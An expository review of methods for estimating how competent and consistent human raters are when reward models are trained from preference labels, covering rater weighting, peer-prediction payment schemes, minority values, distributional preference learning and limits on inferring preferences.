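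Those comparison methods were easy to beat. The three raters had β = 0, 0.01 and 50, so choosing a rater at random wasted about two thirds of the questions on raters who were guessing or nearly guessing. The fixed-schedule methods always asked the rater with β = 0.01, who picks the better kind of paper only 52% of the time even at the largest gap in the example.

Prices can also make the middle option the worst value. In a second simulation, COVID-19 tests replaced the raters: a symptom survey at $1.20 (β = 0.36), an antigen test at $42 (β = 1.32) and a PCR test at $62 (β = 2.54). On close comparisons, where information grows with β², a dollar spent on surveys buys about as much information as a dollar spent on PCR tests, and more than twice as much as a dollar spent on antigen tests.

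### Checking raters without an answer key

Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential papers from developers in 2020 and 2022 treat all feedback as coming from one person, although raters and researchers disagreed 23–37% of the time. NVIDIA, by contrast, selected specialist raters for HelpSteer3-Preference by degree or work experience.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Meta, describe checks by an expert as the usual method in industry. They assume that a rater judges a share $q$ of pairs carefully and answers the rest at random, as in BBQ, and ask how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a good $q$ from a bad one. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert who knows how the whole population would vote on every pair had to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater. The fourth dataset had mostly clear-cut pairs and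 required far fewer. Liu and colleagues argue that if a rater gives 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford so many expert checks might as well have the experts do the labelling.

They propose showing the rater some pairs twice and counting how often the two labels match. The probability of a match is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ/2 is the chance that a rater who judges carefully both times gives different labels. Suppose 75% of people prefer the same answer on every pair, and an expert always names that answer. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 75% of the time, and a rater with $q = 0.8$ agrees 70% of the time. Telling them apart with 5% errors takes about 860 checks. With repeated pairs and δ = 0.1, the match rates are 95% and 86%, and about 110 repeats are enough.

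The saving depends on why people disagree. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small because a careful person should have a stable preference, even if other people prefer the other answer. Under the noisy-perception account of the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison has new noise, so a careful rater who prefers one answer 75% of the time matches their own earlier label only 62.5% of the time, which makes δ = 0.75. The developer would then need about 4,100 repeats, far more than the number of expert checks.

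Self-consistency also measures attention rather than knowledge. A rater who always picks the longer answer gives the same label both times. So does one who always picks the left-hand answer, unless the developer swaps the answers' positions before showing the pair again. Raters who notice the repetition can repeat their earlier choice from memory.

### Paying for careful labels

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and argues that the design of the feedback scheme affects which preferences a developer observes. Liu and colleagues study two ways of linking pay to the results of monitoring. A *binary contract* pays a bonus if the rater's score passes a threshold, while a *linear contract* raises pay steadily with the score. The rater chooses how careful to be, and being careful takes effort.

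They compare the company's outcome with the best it could achieve if it could observe care directly. With $n$ monitored labels that each carry Fisher information $I$ about the rater's care, the shortfall is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I n \log n}} \quad \text{(binary)}, \qquad \frac{1}{I n} \quad \text{(linear)}$$

Quadrupling the number of monitored labels therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under a linear contract, but only to slightly less than half under a binary one. No other contract improves on the linear rate. Binary contracts were optimal in earlier work, which assumed that workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues assume instead that raters can take slightly less care on any number of pairs, which seems closer to how people label.

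A developer who has neither experts nor test questions can pay raters for agreeing with each other, which is called *peer prediction*. Suppose a rater earns a 10-cent bonus each time their label matches a randomly chosen peer's. By the agreement formula, a rater who takes care raises the chance of a match from 50% to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 b_i b_j$. A rater with 90% accuracy and a peer with 80% accuracy match 74% of the time, so the first rater earns an average of 2.4 cents more per label by taking care than by guessing. If the peer guesses, the first rater earns nothing extra by taking care.

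The payments can also penalise lying. In a two-person example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), a rater expects to receive 0.54 for honest work, 0 for laziness and −0.74 for lying, provided the other rater is honest. But with a plain agreement bonus, raters who all pick the longer answer earn the bonus every time, and a specialist who spots an error that others miss loses money by reporting it.

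Even when honesty gives raters the highest average score, paying a bonus only above a threshold score can remove the incentive to be honest. A rater who has almost no chance of reaching the threshold honestly may prefer a riskier strategy with a lower average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore require that, for every possible score, honesty give a rater at least as high a chance of reaching it as any other strategy does. They find that no earlier peer-prediction scheme meets this condition without strong assumptions, and propose one that does when each report has only two possible values, as a preference label without ties does.

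Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove a similar guarantee for rankings. They score each rater by how many pairs of items the rater and one random peer put in the same order. The guarantee holds for a broad class of models that includes Thurstone's, and the scheme allows raters to differ and to judge only some of the items. Their experiments used simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences.

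## When disagreement is not a lack of competence

Scoring raters by how often they agree, or paying them for it, makes sense if each pair has one truly better answer and raters who disagree with the rest are mistaken. Nearly all the estimates of competence so far depend on this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a question about who governs a country, but less so for how blunt an answer about a failing marriage should be. Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters hold different values, fitting a single reward goes beyond estimation because it also sets a trade-off between those values, usually without anyone having chosen it.

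### A consistent minority

Suppose ten raters label the same pairs. Eight prefer direct answers and two prefer tactful ones, and each picks the answer that is better by their own standard 90% of the time. The two standards favor the same answer on 70% of pairs and conflict on the other 30%. By the majority's standard, a tactful rater is right on 90% of the pairs where the standards agree and 10% of those where they conflict, or 66% overall. The agreement formula gives exactly this figure when applied to a tactful rater and two direct ones.

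The tactful raters therefore get a score of 66% and the direct ones 90%, although all ten are equally careful. In a weighted vote, each tactful rater has a weight of 0.7 and each direct rater 2.2. If seven direct raters pick the direct answer on a conflicting pair and the other three pick the tactful one, the estimated probability that the direct answer is better exceeds 99.99%, even though a fifth of the raters prefer the tactful answer. If the developer had hired eight tactful raters and two direct ones, the scores would be reversed without anyone labelling differently.

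Training on these scores weakens the minority's influence further. In RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' method, a tactful rater's η settles at 0.7 if the model gives the majority's answer a 90% probability on every pair. When that rater picks the tactful answer on a conflicting pair, the label moves the reward gap with a strength of 0.11, compared with 0.90 under plain DPO.

The two tactful raters agree with each other on 82% of pairs, but they would agree on only 55% if their departures from the majority were independent errors. The labels therefore show that the two raters have something in common. However, two raters who mistakenly treat length as a sign of quality would also agree more than independent errors predict, so the developer can't tell from this agreement whether the tactful raters are wrong.

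With three groups, there may be no ranking that represents the raters as a whole. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of the labels favour answer A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. This happens, for instance, if three equally large groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Each preference implies a reward gap of 0.69 under the Bradley–Terry model, so the gaps around the loop would have to add up to 2.08, but for any set of rewards they add up to zero.

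The plain Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward. A model that estimates a separate accuracy for each rater can fit the labels better by taking one group's ranking as the truth, which makes that group always right and the other two right on a third of the pairs. The reverse of that ranking fits equally well and makes the same group always wrong. Requiring a positive average advantage selects the first solution, while assuming that most raters beat chance selects the second. Neither assumption determines which group should be called competent, because the groups' positions are symmetrical.

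A more detailed reward model doesn't solve this problem. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The second comes from conflicts that no single reward can fit. Its lower bound grows with detail, because a more detailed model exposes more of these conflicts. In their experiments, which included MT-bench, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

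### Is the estimated preference only a summary?

Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection that no single preference is correct. They write that the hidden verdict RGPO infers for each pair is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", and call it a statistical summary of conflicting labels. This describes the output fairly, since a plain majority vote also summarizes conflicting labels.

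But the reply doesn't justify the reliability scores. RGPO scores raters by how well their labels match the inferred verdicts. If these verdicts are only a summary, the scores measure how typical a rater's preferences are, and the developer needs some other reason to give typical people more influence. Huang and colleagues also don't consistently treat the verdicts as only a summary. In the same passage, they say that the hidden verdict reflects the ground-truth difference in quality, and in their introduction they list cultural background, capability and attention as sources of differences in reliability.

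It is unclear whether RGPO gave less weight to raters with a real minority view in the experiments. Most raters who scored below 0.4 on MultiPref had labelled very few pairs, so their scores are weak evidence of either incompetence or different preferences. Dropping the supposed ties may matter more. If raters split on some of those pairs because they wanted different things, the model received no training on those conflicts.

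### What a pooled reward measures

Even if all raters are treated as equally competent, the training method still has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, or a momentary lapse. They prove that with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one of the others.

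According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly support and others reject, and critics say this gives bland answers an advantage. They add that reducing labels to majority verdicts before training makes the reward model follow the *Copeland rule* instead, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

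Neither rule accounts for how much each rater has at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot that helps students apply to college, and its raters are mostly high-income customers. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

Suppose 80% of raters have high incomes and lose 1 unit of reward when an answer mentions a grant, while the other 20% are low-income students who gain 10. Mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of labels oppose it. If the low-income students gained only 2, mentioning it would be worse by 0.4, yet raters who make no errors would give the same labels in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. Estimating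 competence would make the outcome worse in this example, because the low-income students would look unreliable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context only adds independent random error of the same kind to every answer. The two rankings can differ when the context matters more for some answers than for others, as income does here.

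### Distributional preference learning

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning* (DPL), estimates a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability of a preference is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

This is the curve of the Thurstone model, but the spread belongs to the answers instead of the rater. If the mean rewards of two answers differ by 1, the probability that the one with the higher mean is preferred is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards, so it can represent raters who split into two camps.

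Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial answers numbered from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 gives everyone a reward equal to its number. An answer at 0.8 or above gives twice its number in half of the cases and zero in the other half, so its average reward still equals its number. Borda count ranks an answer at 0.9 below one at 0.5, and an ordinary reward model closely followed this ranking. DPL correctly gave the answers above 0.8 a wide range of rewards.

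They then used HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its data doesn't include which standard a rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in rewards that the answers explain. With the first version of DPL, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their values for the same labels differ so much that a single $r^2$ is hard to interpret without a comparison.

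The range of rewards can also help with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious versions score an answer by the bottom 1% of its range of rewards.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
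|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with separate reward values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL alone made the reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers, so the improvement came from judging answers cautiously. It also lowered accuracy by about two points compared with the ordinary model, although Siththaranjan and colleagues say accuracy was not harmed.

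Distributional preference learning (DPL) detects that labels depend on something the reward model can't see, called hidden context, but doesn't identify what it is. Hidden context includes both different values and irrational choices, and either can widen the range of scores DPL predicts for an answer. The DPL paper recommends that developers examine the answers with the widest ranges by hand.

### Raters without a settled preference

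Some raters may have no stable preference to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types. Each example in the table shows one rater's scores for the same answer to the same prompt. The examples come from PRISM, where people scored answers on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
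| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task or the rater's attention failed | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, though it may not be firm | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and allow for different values |

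Four proposed tests check a rater's consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or compare the rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value.

One paper reports 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave the same answer scores at least 15 points apart. It classifies 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These figures cover only inconsistent responses, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The paper also reports that all inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. But it partly defines a non-attitude by content that gives no basis for a preference, so this result largely follows from the definition.

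It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The main text reports that the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs of near-identical items. An appendix reports 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, using the same similarity threshold.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

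To compare raters across the whole dataset, they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected for random groups of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary. A careful rater who considers some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous will also get a high ratio, so the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgments.

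Raters with a below-median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other raters did. This is the difference between the two halves, although the abstract describes it as the shift from removing inconsistent raters. If the halves gave similar numbers of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

The earlier figure of 18.6% for reversed majority verdicts should be read with similar caution. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. They didn't test a randomly chosen half, which would show how many verdicts change because they are close to the threshold.

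Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters were also more lenient, which supports the idea that inconsistency isn't just random noise. Their results don't show that the stricter raters were right. The researchers also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

Inconsistency also depended more on the theme than on the rater. In the statistical model for PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variance in the ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between raters for about a ninth. A single consistency score per rater would therefore miss most of the variation.

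A rater who scores answers inconsistently can still give consistent pairwise labels. For example, a rater may use the scale differently on two days, scoring one answer 87 and then 54, but prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than judging an abstract value, and that raters probably have stable preferences when the difference in quality is clear.

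A rater can pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer instructions when raters interpret the question differently, and personalised models when their values differ.

### When raters agree and are wrong

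Disagreement can reflect legitimate preferences, and high agreement can hide mistakes. Two of the reworded pairs from PluriHarms show why it matters whether raters err in the same direction. One pair was about finding weaknesses in software. About 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between the two versions, but the changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair was about how to override safety systems in a nuclear reactor. There, 24% of raters changed their score by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7.

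If the two reactor requests are equivalent, the wording influenced many raters in the same direction. But a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have had a good reason to score these two differently, since one is a request to ignore alarms and the other is a request to suppress automatic shutdown. The raters were also scoring harm rather than comparing answers, so their ratings are only indirect evidence that raters share mistakes when they compare answers.

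Evidence closer to pairwise labels comes from *Chatbot Arena*, where users seem to have overlooked factual errors. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes the likely result in training: reward models often put too much weight on length or on agreeing with the user, and too little on factual correctness. The paper attributes this largely to raters who can't judge answers accurately because of gaps in their knowledge, limited resources or cognitive biases.

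One paper proposes changing the Bradley–Terry model to account for how closely a rater's label is likely to match their true preferences. It tested this where raters were likely to be unreliable, and reports that the resulting models gave factuality more weight than models trained with existing methods. Other proposals include asking raters only questions they can answer easily, giving them an AI assistant, and relying mainly on feedback from AI, but the paper argues that it is unclear how practical these are at scale.

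A simplified example shows how such a model could help. Suppose every pair contains a correct, hedged answer and a crisp, wrong one. Raters choose the correct answer 85% of the time when they can check the facts, but only 30% of the time when they can't. If raters can check half of the pairs, the correct answer gets 57.5% of the labels overall, which implies a reward gap of 0.30 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer knows which pairs raters could check and estimates the value of correctness from those alone, the estimated gap is 1.73.

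The improvement comes from information about the raters' knowledge that isn't in their labels. If the developer wrongly assumes that raters can't check a certain kind of claim, the method will discard informed judgments. A developer could also misuse the method to dismiss a preference they dislike.

### Why choices don't separate values from mistakes

The rater with β = 2 in the earlier example gave correctness a weight of 1.2 and crispness a weight of 1.7. The true weights were 2 and 1, so this rater was mistaken. But someone who values crispness more than correctness, with true weights of 1.2 and 1.7, would behave in the same way. So would an adversary whose true weights are −1.2 and −1.7 and who tries to pick the worse answer. All three choose each answer with the same probability on every possible pair, so collecting more labels can't distinguish them.

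Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Any behaviour is compatible with many combinations of what a person wants and how they pursue it. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong combinations are about as simple as the true one. For example, we can always describe a person as perfectly rational and wanting to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring someone's preferences requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't all come from observing behaviour.

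The competence models assume, for example, that raters err independently or that their perceived weights are centred on the true ones. These assumptions can be reasonable, particularly for factual questions, but a good fit to the labels doesn't confirm them.

### Evidence beyond the labels

Repeating questions can distinguish the tactful minority from careless raters. Suppose a rater's errors are independent each time a question is asked. A tactful rater, who follows their own values 90% of the time, gives the same label twice on 82% of pairs. Someone who shares the majority's values but is right only 66% of the time repeats their label on 55%. About 30 repeated pairs would be enough to tell these two raters apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

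Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The relative cost is much higher when each rater judges few items. For HelpSteer3-Preference, 15 to 20 repeats per rater would increase the original cost by roughly 50% to 100%.

When the disagreement is about a fact, an expert check can distinguish a stable preference from a stable false belief, which asking the rater to repeat the comparison can't do. If the developer shows a rater reliable evidence that the preferred answer is wrong and the rater changes their mind, the original label was probably a mistake by the rater's own standard. A change of mind is weaker evidence of a mistake if the rater saw only another person's verdict, since they may have deferred to authority. When the disagreement is about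 how tactful an answer should be, an expert has no special authority to decide what the rater should prefer.

Asking raters for their reasons helps to distinguish mistakes, such as choosing a false answer because it "seems more accurate", from value judgments, such as choosing a correct answer because it is gentler. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, as part of a thorough validation that adds at least 50% to the cost of the labels. But stated reasons can be unreliable, because a rater who forms a preference on the spot may also make up the reason for it.

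If the interviews show that raters understand "helpful" differently, a developer can ask them separately which answer is more accurate and which is kinder. The developer can then score raters' competence at judging accuracy using facts an expert can check. For kindness, the developer can keep the labels of consistent raters who disagree and decide openly how much each group's preferences should count.
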